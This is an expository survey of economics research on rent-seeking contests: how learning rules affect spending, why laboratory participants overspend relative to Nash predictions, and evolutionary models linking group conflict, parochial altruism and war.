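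A contestant who cannot work out a best reply might raise its effort when the last unit brought in more than it cost, and lower it otherwise. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, prove that this rule, called gradient ascent, can be chaotic even for identical contestants. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, chaos occurs if everyone responds to a 10% return on the last unit of effort by adding at least 30% of the Nash effort. With many contestants the Nash effort is small, so even small absolute changes in effort can cause chaos.

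As a steadier alternative, Cheung and colleagues propose that firms reinvest what they received in the previous round. They prove that this leads to a market equilibrium, in which firms ignore their own influence on prices. In a contest for a single shared prize, the money received adds up to the prize's value, V, so total spending reaches V after one round unless someone runs out of funds. Two contestants who each spend 25 on a prize of 100 receive 50 each, reinvest all of it, and make no profit from then on. Total spending of 100 is close to the Nash total of 99 for a hundred contestants, but it is twice the Nash total of 50 for two.

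### Copying the best earner

When contestants share the prize in proportion to effort, they can see what each effort earned, and the biggest spender earns the most as long as total effort is below the prize value V. Suppose three contestants spend 10, 20 and 30 on a prize of 100. Their net earnings are 6.7, 13.3 and 20. If all then copy the 30, total effort rises to 90 and each earns only 3.3. Anyone who tries 31 still earns more than the others, so copying keeps raising spending until the total reaches 100. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) uses this argument to show that imitation with small random changes leads to full dissipation.

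The outcome is different if one contestant wins the whole prize, because the top earner is then normally the winner, who may just have been lucky. Bigger spenders win more often, so the winner's spending tends to be above average, and copying the winner makes spending drift upwards. For example, if three contestants spend 10, 20 and 30, and their chances of winning are proportional to their spending, the average is 20 but the winner's expected spending is 23.3.

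Nothing in this rule stops the drift at V. Even if everyone spends slightly more than the prize is worth, the winner loses much less than the others, so they still copy the winner. But the drift is weak once efforts are similar, because the winner's expected effort exceeds the average by only the variance of the efforts divided by their average. Fallucchi and colleagues simulate three contestants with a prize of 1,000 and random changes in effort of up to 5. At efforts around 500, the upward drift is only about 0.01 per round, so chance matters far more than drift over their 60 rounds.

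Sano analyses imitation of the best earner for other values of r, with a shared prize. Contestants who only copy each other can settle on any common effort, so the long-run result depends on rare experiments in which someone tries a different effort. From any common effort, a contestant who switches to the evolutionarily stable effort, rV/n, earns more than the rest, and the others can then copy the switch. If r is below n/(n−1), a single experiment cannot move the group away again. As experiments become rarer, the group spends a larger share of its time at rV/n, even when everyone loses money there.

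Sano extends this result to values of r up to n, but the extension looks doubtful. With four contestants and r = 3, each would spend 75 on a prize of 100 and lose 50. A contestant who spent nothing would then do better than the rest, and everyone could copy it. Once all were spending nothing, a single contestant could profit by trying any effort below 100, and the others could copy that too, so imitation gives no reason to expect the group to settle at 75.

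Lasting overdissipation disappears under Sano's modified rule that nobody copies a loss. Take four contestants with r = 1.2 and a prize of 100. Spending still climbs past the Nash effort of 22.5 because the most successful contestants are making a profit. When all four spend 25, they break even. If one then tries 26, it loses 0.1 and the others lose 0.3 each. Ordinary imitators would copy the smaller loss and continue towards 30. Under Sano's rule, those who reconsider cut their spending to zero, and the climb can start again.

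This safeguard depends on contestants sharing the prize. If one contestant takes everything, a winner who spent 30 makes 70, even though spending 30 loses 5 on average. A contestant who looks only at the latest winner sees no loss, and so has no reason to reject that level of spending.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

Contestants who cannot see their rivals' efforts or earnings can still learn from their own. Under reinforcement learning, they choose an effort more often if it has earned them a lot in the past. Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, explains that this should lead to the Nash equilibrium in the long run, but that random prizes and changing rivals slow this process.

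Suppose one rival always spends 25 and the prize is 100. Spending 25 earns 25 on average, while spending 50 earns only 16.7. But in any single contest, spending 25 brings either 75 or −25, and spending 50 brings either 50 or −50. A contestant would have to try each amount about 270 times before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Telling 25 from 30 by the same standard would take almost 100,000 tries of each. If the contestants shared the prize and the rival kept to 25, one try of each amount would be enough to tell which earned more.

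Rivals are learning too, so an old result may be a poor guide to what the same effort would earn now. It helps to know what other efforts would have earned in the same round. In Masiliūnas's experiment, average spending was close to the Nash level only when participants had this information and shared the prize. Elkind and colleagues suggest future research on learning from wins and losses alone in Tullock contests.

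Contestants may instead follow a no-regret learning rule. A contestant's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single effort in every round. A rule has no regret if average regret per round falls to zero or below. If everyone follows such a rule, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *No-Regret Learning from Partially Observed Data in Repeated Auctions* (2019) explains. In this pattern of choices, nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed effort.

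The no-regret standard rules out lasting overdissipation for the same reason that Nash equilibrium does. A contestant can always spend zero, so one without regret cannot lose money on average in the long run. At the evolutionarily stable effort with four contestants and r = 1.2, each loses 5 per round and would regret not having stayed out. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) also shows that if a no-regret learning rule converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, so these learners cannot settle at a fixed effort such as rV/n when that effort is not a Nash equilibrium.

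Whether spending converges depends on the contest. *Quasi-Proportional Mechanisms* (2009) uses the fact that average efforts approach the Nash equilibrium in a class of games called socially concave, which includes Tullock contests with r up to 1. One learning method that achieves this is gradient ascent with shrinking steps, which avoids the lasting chaos that Cheung and colleagues found with constant steps. Convergence can be slow because the guaranteed error falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

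### Auctions and waiting games

If two bidders in an all-pay auction take turns making their best reply to each other's last bid, their bids never settle. Each tops the other by a cent until the bids approach the value of the prize. One bidder then drops to zero, the other cuts its bid to a cent, and the cycle repeats. With a prize of 100, total bids range from almost nothing to almost 200 and average about 100.

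Fictitious play does better with two bidders. A bidder cannot affect what the rival pays, so adding the rival's bid to each bidder's payoff does not change which bid is best. The two payoffs then always add up to V, so one bidder's gain is the other's loss. In such games with a finite list of possible bids, bid frequencies under fictitious play approach a Nash equilibrium, though the bids themselves can keep cycling. The play of two no-regret learners also approaches an equilibrium on average. Ghosh and Goldberg trace this link between contests and constant-sum games to Moulin and Vial (1978).

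When bidders know only their own values for the prize, the evidence still favours convergence. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) reports experiments in which the no-regret property explains convergence in all-pay auctions generally, but explains it in first-price auctions, where only the winner pays, only for certain distributions of values.

The tie-breaking rule can also affect whether learning converges. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that in first-price auctions with two bidders, fictitious play can fail to converge under the usual rule for ties but converges if tied bidders get nothing. This result does not carry over directly to all-pay auctions, where losers also pay.

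Wars of attrition in large populations can also fail to settle. In *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example that does not converge to a Nash equilibrium when contestants can choose any waiting time, although versions with a finite list of times do converge. A simulation that allows only whole-minute waits could therefore look stable when the exact model is not. The paper also presents a continuous variant of the game that is stable.

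The table compares the rules for equal contestants in Tullock contests. The best-reply entries assume r = 1.

| Learning rule | Information needed | Where spending settles |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply, all at once | Payoff rule and rivals' latest total effort | Nash effort with up to four contestants; unstable with five or more |
| Best reply, one at a time | The same | Nash effort |
| Gradual best reply | The same | Nash effort |
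| Fictitious play | Payoff rule and rivals' past efforts | Nash effort, if everyone must make a minimum effort |
| Reinvesting the last share of the prize | Own share | Total of V, if nobody runs out of funds |
| Copying the best earner, shared prize | Everyone's effort and earnings | rV/n each, for r below n/(n−1) |
| The same, but never copying a loss | The same | For r above 1, V/n each or zero |
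| Copying the last winner of the whole prize | Winner's effort | No resting point; upward drift |
| Reinforcement | Own efforts and payoffs | Nash effort in the long run, but very slowly if prizes are random |
| No-regret learning | Own payoffs, and what other efforts would have earned or an estimate of it | Average effort approaches Nash for r up to 1; average total never stays above V |

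## Do people overspend in contest experiments, and does seeing rivals' earnings make it worse?

Most people who compete for money in a laboratory contest spend well above the Nash level. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 studies of Tullock contests with r = 1 and equal contestants. The median excess over the Nash level was 72%. The excess was statistically significant in 28 of the studies and ranged from 10% to 256%.

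For a prize of 100, an excess of 72% brings total effort to 86 with two contestants and to 129 with four, which is more than the prize. In several of the studies, participants lost money on average.

In a typical session, students play 10 to 30 rounds on computers in groups of two to four. Each round, the experimenter gives everyone a budget, often as large as the prize, and they decide how much of it to spend. A computer draws the winner, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to their spending. Participants keep whatever they did not spend, plus any prize, and exchange their points for cash at the end. Spending varies widely between people, and the same person's spending often jumps from one round to the next.

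### Seeing rivals' results

Contestants who see their rivals' results can copy whoever earned most, which tends to raise spending. They can also work out a best reply, which lowers spending if the group is spending too much. Fallucchi and colleagues tested which effect is stronger. They put 123 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. Each round, every student had a budget of 1,000 points and competed for a prize of 1,000. In the Nash equilibrium, each student would spend 222 points, for a group total of 667.

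Some groups shared the prize in proportion to spending, while in others one person won all of it in a lottery. Within each type of contest, people in some groups saw only their own spending and earnings, while people in others saw everyone's.

| Prize | Results shown | Average total effort, rounds 1–30 | Average total effort, rounds 31–60 | Late effort as a share of the Nash level | Late rounds with total effort above the prize |
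|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Own | 842 | 657 | 98% | 6% |
| Shared | Everyone's | 884 | 794 | 119% | 23% |
| Lottery | Own | 1,152 | 1,110 | 167% | 59% |
| Lottery | Everyone's | 916 | 752 | 113% | 26% |

In the later rounds, seeing everyone's results raised spending on a shared prize by about a fifth and lowered spending in lotteries by about a third. Both differences were statistically significant, although there were only ten or eleven groups of each kind.

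The effect reverses because contestants learn much more from their own results when the prize is shared. Someone who spends 200 and receives 250 can infer that total effort was 800, so their rivals spent 600, which is enough to work out a best reply. Seeing everyone's results mainly adds the chance to copy the best earner, who was usually the biggest spender.

If people had only copied the best earner, total effort would have reached 1,000, but they paid more attention to their best reply. In the later rounds with a shared prize, a gap of 100 points between someone's last effort and their best reply moved their next effort by about 50 points. A gap of 100 points between their last effort and the best earner's moved it by only about 10.

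In a lottery, contestants who see only their own results learn whether they won, but almost nothing about what their rivals spent. In the later rounds, these participants spent an average of 370 each, although the best reply to two rivals spending that much is only about 120. Seeing their rivals' spending would have given them a clear reason to cut back. They lost an average of 37 points per round, but luck makes a loss that small hard to notice. In those rounds, 70% of them earned less than they would have by spending nothing.

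Participants who saw everyone's results in a lottery also copied the last winner to some extent, but the best reply influenced them about five times as much.

Spending averaged 98% of the Nash level, but individuals varied widely around it. In those groups, the biggest and smallest spenders were 363 points apart on average over the whole session, more than the Nash effort itself.

### Hidden spending and familiar faces

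Lottery contestants spent less when they could see each other's spending, so Fallucchi and colleagues ran a follow-up to test whether people would choose to reveal their own. Ten new groups could buy public or private lottery tickets, which cost the same and gave the same chance of winning. Rivals could see only the public ones.

Most people hid their spending. Private tickets accounted for 70% of it in the first half of the session and 88% in the second. Total effort in the later rounds averaged 1,196, which is 79% above the Nash level and similar to the result when nobody could see their rivals' spending. Mandatory disclosure might therefore reduce spending in a winner-take-all contest where voluntary disclosure would not. The main experiment suggests that disclosure could increase spending if lobbyists shared the prize.

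Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016), in *Facing Your Opponents*, found that seeing rivals' results hardly changed total effort in lotteries. Their participants competed in groups of four for 20 rounds. In Fallucchi and colleagues' summary of the results, total effort was 194% of the Nash level when people saw only their own results and 189% when they saw everyone's. With a prize of 80, those totals were about 116 and 113. Seeing everyone's results did make participants' efforts more alike.

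The shorter session may explain the difference between the two experiments. In the first 20 rounds of Fallucchi and colleagues' lotteries, the effect of feedback was not statistically significant either. People seem to need many rounds to learn from feedback.

Mago and colleagues also showed some participants photographs of their rivals, and these participants spent less. Letting rivals talk reduces spending much more. Sheremeta describes an experiment in which two contestants who could communicate usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, participants often let a coin flip decide who got the prize, even when the result wasn't binding. Many people therefore seem to recognise that the contest is wasteful and will avoid it if they can coordinate.

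### Seeing what other choices would have earned

People can still overspend when they share the prize and see what a rival spent. Masiliūnas tested whether they do so because their own results give them too little information. In the first of two experiments, 144 participants in Maastricht competed in pairs for a prize of 8, with a new opponent each round. The Nash equilibrium effort was 2. After each round, everyone could see their opponent's effort. From round 11 to round 30, they could also look up what every other effort would have earned them in that round.

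In the last ten rounds, after this extra information had stopped, average effort was 1.99 when participants shared the prize and 3.28 when they competed for it in a lottery. Both members of a pair chose 2 in 88% of shared contests and 3% of lotteries. When Masiliūnas asked what effort participants would recommend to a friend, 81% of those who had shared the prize recommended 2, compared with 8% of those who had played the lottery.

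A second experiment in Singapore separated the effect of the information from the effect of sharing. It took place online, and the 142 participants could choose any whole number from 0 to 80. The Nash effort was 20. Average efforts in the last ten rounds were:

| | After seeing what other choices would have earned | Without this information |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prize | 19.9 | 27.4 |
| Lottery | 40.1 | 28.9 |

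Overspending disappeared only when people shared the prize and had the extra information. With a shared prize, people can see clearly from the information that they would have earned more by spending less. In a lottery, losers often see that they would have won the whole prize by spending more. This could explain why average spending was higher among lottery players who had the information, though that difference was not statistically significant.

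These lottery players saw their opponent's last effort, yet they overspent far more than the lottery players in Fallucchi and colleagues' Nottingham experiment who saw everyone's results. One possible reason is that the Nottingham groups stayed together, so a rival's last effort was a better predictor of their next.

### What explains the overspending?

The best-supported explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes and learn slowly from noisy results. Some participants probably also spend more because they enjoy winning and want to beat others.

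Wrong guesses about rivals' spending can't explain the largest efforts, because in a contest with r = 1 the best reply to any level of rival spending is at most a quarter of the prize. In the late rounds of Masiliūnas's first experiment, 72% of the lottery players' choices exceeded that amount.

Attitudes to risk don't explain overspending either. People who dislike risk or losses tend to spend less in contests, and most participants in experiments dislike risk.

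People may also misjudge their chances, since they tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. Using a standard formula for this bias, Sheremeta calculates that 15 contestants would each spend 7% of the prize instead of the Nash level of 6%. Two contestants would each spend 13% instead of 25%, because they would underrate their even chance of winning, but pairs usually overspend in experiments.

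#### Mistakes and slow learning

If confused participants choose at random from their budget, a larger budget should lead to higher spending. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the Nash effort was 22.5. Participants with a budget of 60 spent an average of 29.3, and those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. Purely random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. In the only two studies in the review without significant overspending, people had budgets that were small compared with the prize.

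A larger budget may also affect spending by making people feel richer. People spend less when they have to earn the budget first, which suggests that some overspending comes from treating the budget as free money. If so, people would overspend less outside the laboratory.

Mistakes can also explain why overspending grows with the number of contestants. Sheremeta reports that Lim, Matros and Turocy found spending above the Nash prediction by 30% with two contestants, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize. The prize was 1,000 and each contestant had a budget of 1,200, so someone who chooses at random spends 600 on average regardless of the number of contestants, while the Nash effort falls from 250 with two contestants to about 99 with nine.

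Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in a comment also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed 39 results from the studies in Sheremeta's review. Each extra contestant added about 20 percentage points to overspending. It was also about 45 points higher when people played only once and so had no chance to learn. Overspending rose with the budget until the budget reached about 1.4 times the prize, and then fell. These are comparisons between experiments that differed in many ways, all in five Western countries, and the analysis gave small and large studies the same weight.

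Making the contest easier to understand also reduces overspending. Most experiments explain the odds as a formula. *That's the ticket* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy, 2019) compared this with a familiar raffle in which people buy numbered tickets. In the raffle, initial spending was significantly lower, and people moved more quickly towards the spending that would earn them the most. Both results held at two universities on different continents.

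People who overspend have little incentive to correct their mistake. If two contestants each have a budget equal to the prize and one spends the Nash equilibrium amount, the other loses only about 7% of their expected earnings by spending twice that amount.

#### Pleasure in winning

After 30 rounds of a contest with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants to compete once more for a prize of zero, and over 40% still spent something. They tended to be those who had spent more in the earlier rounds, although the correlation was only 0.31. Sheremeta notes that some may have felt obliged to bid because the experimenter asked them to, and that people who misunderstood the earlier contest may also have misunderstood this one.

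Pleasure in winning would have to be very strong to explain the usual overspending by itself. If it acts like an addition to the prize, it would have to be worth 72% of the prize to produce the median result.

One contest in Masiliūnas's first experiment tested whether people overspend because they enjoy winning lotteries. Participants received a guaranteed share of the prize for what they spent, and the money they kept went into a lottery. If this explanation were right, they should have spent less than the Nash effort of 2, but they spent 2.60 on average in the last ten rounds. When both spending and keeping money involved a lottery, they spent 2.95. Average effort was above the Nash level in every version with random payoffs.

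#### Wanting to beat rivals

People who care about earning more than their rivals should spend more than the Nash effort even when they understand the contest perfectly. There is some evidence that people differ in how they feel about rivals' earnings. Sheremeta describes a study by Balafoutas and colleagues in which participants first made separate choices that revealed their attitudes to other people's earnings. Those who were spiteful or disliked inequality then worked significantly harder in a contest. Mago and colleagues classified 67% of their participants as seeking a higher payoff than others, and 51% as taking pleasure in winning.

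But people also overspend against computer opponents, whose earnings they have no obvious reason to envy, according to a 2017 experiment by Cox that Masiliūnas cites. In another experiment, people overspent less against computers when they knew the computers' choices in advance. That result doesn't show how much overspending usually comes from rivalry, because knowing an opponent's choice also makes it easier to find the best reply.

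The effect of group size also counts against rivalry as the main cause. If contestants cared only about their lead over the rest of their group, the excess over the Nash effort would fall from 100% with two contestants to 12.5% with nine. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the excess rose from 30% to 230%.

In Masiliūnas's second experiment, participants who shared the prize and had the extra information spent 19.9 on average, even though they faced human opponents. If each had given the opponent's payoff a negative weight of 10%, they would have spent 22. Rivalry had no visible effect on average spending in this experiment once people could see which choices earned most, though it may be stronger when people face the same opponent repeatedly.

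The experiments thus give only limited support to the idea that relative payoff drives human overspending. The clearest evidence comes from Fallucchi and colleagues' shared contests, where people copied successful rivals and total effort went about 40% of the way from the Nash level to the evolutionarily stable level. Spending in lotteries often went higher, but mainly when people could not see their rivals' earnings.

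### All-pay auctions and other variations

People also tend to overspend in all-pay auctions, according to Sheremeta. Masiliūnas cites Stephenson and Brown (2021) as an exception. Participants in that experiment could adjust their bids continuously and received the average payoff against everyone else's bids, so their payoffs didn't depend on the luck of meeting a particular opponent. The usual overspending did not appear, which fits the explanation that noisy payoffs slow learning.

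Even people who overspend can respond to changes in the rules as theory predicts. Dechenaux and Mago (2023), in *Contests with revisions*, studied two-player contests in which one player's bid sometimes leaked to the other, who could then revise their own. In a lottery contest, leaks should not change expected spending, because the best reply to the Nash effort is the Nash effort. In an all-pay auction, the informed player can narrowly outbid the rival or give up, so expected spending should fall as leaks become more likely. Participants overspent in both contests, but as predicted, a higher chance of leaks reduced spending only in the auction. The informed player gained an advantage in the auction, and in the lottery contest when leaks were very likely.

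*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) tested contests in which people bid in two stages and received different kinds of feedback between stages. Average total bids were similar whatever the feedback, as in equilibrium. But about 10% of the time, someone's two bids added up to more than the prize was worth, which should never happen in equilibrium.

A person's total bid can exceed the value of the prize without a mistake in the second stage. Someone who has already bid 60 for a prize of 100 can't get the 60 back, so bidding another 50 may be worthwhile if it is likely to win the prize. Any mistake came in the first stage. Some people reacted to the feedback in the opposite way, and total bids of zero were more common than predicted.

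In most experiments, losers have no reason to care who wins, but in an election a small party may strongly prefer one of its larger rivals to the other. Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, compared ordinary three-player lotteries with lotteries in which a loser's payoff depended on who won. They chose the prizes and budgets so that both versions had the same Nash efforts. In each version, two players had more at stake than the third.

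Total spending was above the Nash level in the ordinary lotteries, but not significantly different from it when losers cared who won. The change came from the two players with more at stake, who overspent in the ordinary lotteries but stayed close to the Nash effort in the other version. A constant pleasure in winning would not explain this, because it would raise spending in both versions. The player with less at stake overspent in both.

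## Does conflict between groups select for costly effort and spite toward outsiders?

Soldiers, party activists and firms in a trade association compete as members of a group. Each member bears the burden of their own effort, but everyone in the group benefits if it wins, so each would rather leave the work to the others. This free riding lowers spending, while rivalry between the groups raises it. In the simplest model, free riding has a much larger effect than rivalry. Spending rises again when members care about each other or punish those who hold back.

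### Free riding against rivalry

Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, model a contest between two groups, A and B, with n members each. Members choose their efforts separately, and these add up to X_A in group A and X_B in group B. Group A wins with probability X_A/(X_A + X_B), and each member of the winning group receives Q.

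If everyone spends x, one more unit of effort raises a group's chance of winning by 1/(4nx). Setting the expected gain, Q/(4nx), equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives

Nash effort per member = Q/(4n).

Selection on relative payoff raises this by the same factor as in contests between individuals, N/(N−1), where N is now the population of 2n. An extra unit of effort adds as much to the expected winnings of each of the n − 1 teammates as to the spender's, and takes as much from each of the n rivals, so the others' net loss still equals the spender's gain. This gives

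stable effort per member = Q/(4n) × 2n/(2n−1) = Q/(2(2n−1)).

If the winners divide a prize of 100 equally, Q is 100/n and the totals are:

| Members in each group | Total effort of both groups, Nash | Total effort of both groups, stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.3 |

If each group had a single leader who decided for everyone, the totals would be 50 and 100 whatever the group's size. When members decide separately, even groups of two use up only a third of the prize. The share used up is the same if members don't have to divide the prize, as when a town wins a park that all its residents can use. Each member then tries harder, but the prize is worth more to the group as a whole.

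Selection has so little effect because a member's extra effort also benefits teammates, who spend nothing extra themselves. In groups of two, the Nash effort is 6.25. If one member spends 8.3 instead, their expected payoff falls from 18.75 to 18.6. Each rival's falls to 16.8, but the teammate's rises to 20.7. The member who spends more is only about 0.5 ahead of the others' average and is behind their teammate. If the comparison gave teammates and rivals equal weight, the gains and losses would cancel and only the Nash effort could be stable, as in Leininger's contest between two towns.

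### Love for the group or hatred of outsiders?

Konrad and Morath then let preferences evolve instead of efforts. Each person puts a weight of a on every teammate's payoff and −s on every rival's. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences, and each person assumes that everyone shares their own. These preferences lead to the stable effort whenever

(n−1)a + ns = 1/(2n−1).

In groups of two, a weight of one third on the teammate's payoff is enough without any spite, and a weight of minus one sixth on each rival's payoff is enough without any altruism. A mixture of the two also works. The required weights shrink quickly as groups grow, and in groups of five, altruism alone is enough at a weight of under 3%.

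In this argument, successful behavior spreads from individual to individual across both groups, so successful groups don't need to replace unsuccessful ones. Konrad and Morath note that reshuffling everyone into new groups after each contest would not change the result.

The model is weaker evidence for in-group favouritism than the paper's title suggests. Konrad and Morath consider only preferences in which a and s are zero or positive. Without that restriction, a person in a group of two who put a weight of minus one third on everyone else's payoff, including their teammate's, would also choose the stable effort. Such a person wants to earn more than the average of the others. Each person chooses only how much to spend, so selection determines their effort but not whether they favour their teammates.

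### When teammates need each other

Members of a group may have a stronger reason for altruism if one person's work is of little use without the other's. In *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, Cheikbossian (2021) studies a very large population in which individuals are paired at random and k pairs compete for a prize that both members of the winning pair can enjoy in full. Individuals' evolutionary success again depends on their own material payoffs, and in so large a population altruism can spread only because others see it and change their behaviour.

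Two teammates who spend e₁ and e₂ produce a group effort of

(e₁^σ + e₂^σ)^(1/σ).

At σ = 1 the efforts simply add up. At lower values it matters more that both contribute. If one teammate does 95% of the work, the pair's effort is 72% of what an equal division would produce at σ = 0.5, and only 19% at σ = −1. The stable weight on a teammate's payoff is

[(k²−2)(1−σ) − k] / [(k²+2)(1−σ) − k(1−2σ)].

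For a prize worth 100 to each winner, this gives:

| Competing pairs (k) | Effort of each if self-interested | Stable weight on teammate, σ = 0.5 | Effort of each, σ = 0.5 | Stable weight on teammate, σ = −1 | Effort of each, σ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | −33% | 8.3 | 33% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 9% | 12.1 | 85% | 20.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 48% | 11.9 | 105% | 16.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 76% | 7.9 | 107% | 9.3 |

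When one teammate's effort can easily replace the other's, an altruist's partner expects the altruist to work hard and so does less. With only two pairs, this makes spite towards one's own teammate advantageous, because a partner who expects little help works harder. When teammates depend on each other, the altruist's effort makes the partner's effort more useful, so both do more. Having more pairs in the contest also favours altruism in most cases, partly because rivals cut back when they face a more determined pair.

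The result holds only against small changes in preferences. If σ is too close to 1 (above about 0.76 with two pairs), no stable weight exists, and selection keeps favouring more spite within pairs. In the standard model, where efforts add up, selection on visible preferences therefore works against loyalty.

Altruism within pairs also leaves everyone poorer. With two pairs, self-interested people expect to earn 37.5 each. At σ = −1, stable altruism reduces this to 33.3, while at σ = 0.5, stable spite between teammates raises it to 41.7. Altruism helps a pair against its rivals, but when every pair is equally altruistic, each has the same chance of winning as before and spends more. Members still make a profit on average, so total effort remains below the prize's value to the winning pair.

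The results also depend on how the winners share the prize. Cheikbossian notes that dividing it equally gives the same results as a prize both winners can enjoy in full. If each winner's share depends on their own effort, free riding disappears and the contest becomes one between individuals.

*The evolutionary stability of in-group altruism in productive and destructive group contests* considers contests in which effort changes the value of the prize. In a war, fighting destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, while in a patent race, research makes the prize more valuable. Stable altruism within groups is always stronger in destructive contests, where additional effort does more damage. Strongly productive contests lead to spite between teammates, though this is less likely when groups are small or many groups compete.

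### How altruism and war could evolve together

In both of these models, individuals compete to earn more, and a losing group survives. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulate early human groups in which the winners' children replace the dead. People inherit whether they are altruistic or not, and whether they are parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders, or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant people are unwilling to attack outsiders and non-altruists are unwilling to risk death for their group.

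The simulation has 20 groups with 26 adults in each, all of them tolerant and non-altruistic at the start. As *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* sets out, every generation goes through these steps:

1. Each group meets another. The more parochial people there are in either group, the likelier the meeting is to be hostile. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant people gain from each tolerant person on the other side.
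2. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The group with more of them either wins or fights to a draw.
3. Each fighter on both sides has a 14% chance of dying. If one side wins, some of the remaining losers die as well, and more of them when the groups are less equal. Children of the winning group replace the dead on both sides.
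4. Altruists pay 0.01 each to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares.
5. People have children in proportion to their payoffs within the group, with occasional mutations, and a quarter of each group then migrates.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are parochial altruists, and everyone else is tolerant. Meetings between the two groups are hostile 76% of the time, and 20% of hostile meetings lead to war. The stronger group wins 60% of wars, and half of the losers who survived the fighting then die.

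Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds are parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can move from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Within a group, a parochial altruist usually leaves fewer children than a tolerant non-altruist, even after counting the group's better chance of victory. Parochial altruism survives because it also spreads when one group defeats another. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so most wars are between a group with many fighters and one with few. The winners' children fill the places the losers leave empty, and they often inherit the winners' traits. Altruism and hostility each do poorly alone. Altruists without hostility make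 sacrifices whose benefits others share, and hostile people without altruism lose the gains from peaceful contact and never fight.

This mechanism depends on groups remaining different from each other. Larger groups and more migration reduce the share of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths. Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, so the model shows only how such traits could have evolved.

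### Was ancestral warfare common enough?

In the simulation's warlike state, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate more than three times as high, based on archaeology and studies of recent hunter-gatherers. They suggest that war may have caused ten times as large a share of deaths among early humans as among twentieth-century Europeans. Droughts and other shocks in an unstable climate could have made fighting over resources more common.

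Other anthropologists doubt that war was so frequent. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 mobile forager societies. Lone individuals carried out more than half, and most arose from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal quarrels. In *Pinker's List* (2013), Brian Ferguson argues that widely cited estimates of prehistoric war deaths draw on unusually violent sites.

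The simulation would still work if the higher estimate were three times too large. Fry and Söderberg's evidence is a more serious problem, because killings within a group don't help one group replace another. But they counted incidents, and one raid can kill more people than many murders, so we can't tell from their count whether deaths in war fell below 3.6% per generation. Recent foragers may also differ from those who lived 50,000 years ago. The case that parochial altruism is an inherited result of war therefore depends on a death rate that nobody has measured well.

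### Which peaceful divisions would states refuse?

Like envious individuals, states shaped by selection may refuse a peaceful division that would pay them more than fighting, because fighting costs their rivals even more. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, each state acts as a single player. Chance pairs the states in a region of N, and each pair can accept a given division of a prize or fight a Tullock contest over it. A state's strength, b, is its chance of winning if both sides spend the same amount. Self-interested states accept any share of at least b², while states with evolved strategies demand

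b(1 + (N−2)b)/(N−1).

For two equally strong states, the smallest acceptable shares are:

| States in the region (N) | Smallest acceptable share | Divisions that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Equal split only |
| 4 | 33% | 33–67 to 67–33 |
| 10 | 28% | 28–72 to 72–28 |
| Very many (same as Nash) | 25% | 25–75 to 75–25 |

In a region of four states, a state twice as strong as its rival demands a share of at least 52%, whereas a self-interested state would settle for 44%. Self-interested rivals would therefore accept an equal split, but these two would fight. Unequal strength need not make war more likely if the proposed division reflects it.

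In this model, successful decision rules spread among governments because governments that do well keep their rules, while those that do badly fall or try something else. This requires a government's survival to depend on how its country does compared with its neighbours, which is plausible for rival city states but hard to verify.

Laboratory results give the theory some support. The paper describes an experiment by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields in which the stronger player, with b = 0.6, often rejected an equal split, although a self-interested player would have accepted 36%. The evolved rule predicts this rejection only in a population of two, so it fits the result if players compared themselves only with their opponent. In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath, equally strong players rejected a 30% share, although fighting reduced both players' expected payoffs to about 12%. A dislike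 of unfair offers could explain that result just as well.

### What groups do in the laboratory

People who fight in groups overspend even more than individuals do, despite the temptation to free ride. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010), Klaus Abbink, Jordi Brandts, Benedikt Herrmann and Henrik Orzen set groups of four against each other. In theory, a group should spend as much in total as a single contestant, but the groups spent substantially more. Near the end of the experiment, their material losses were 257% of the predicted level.

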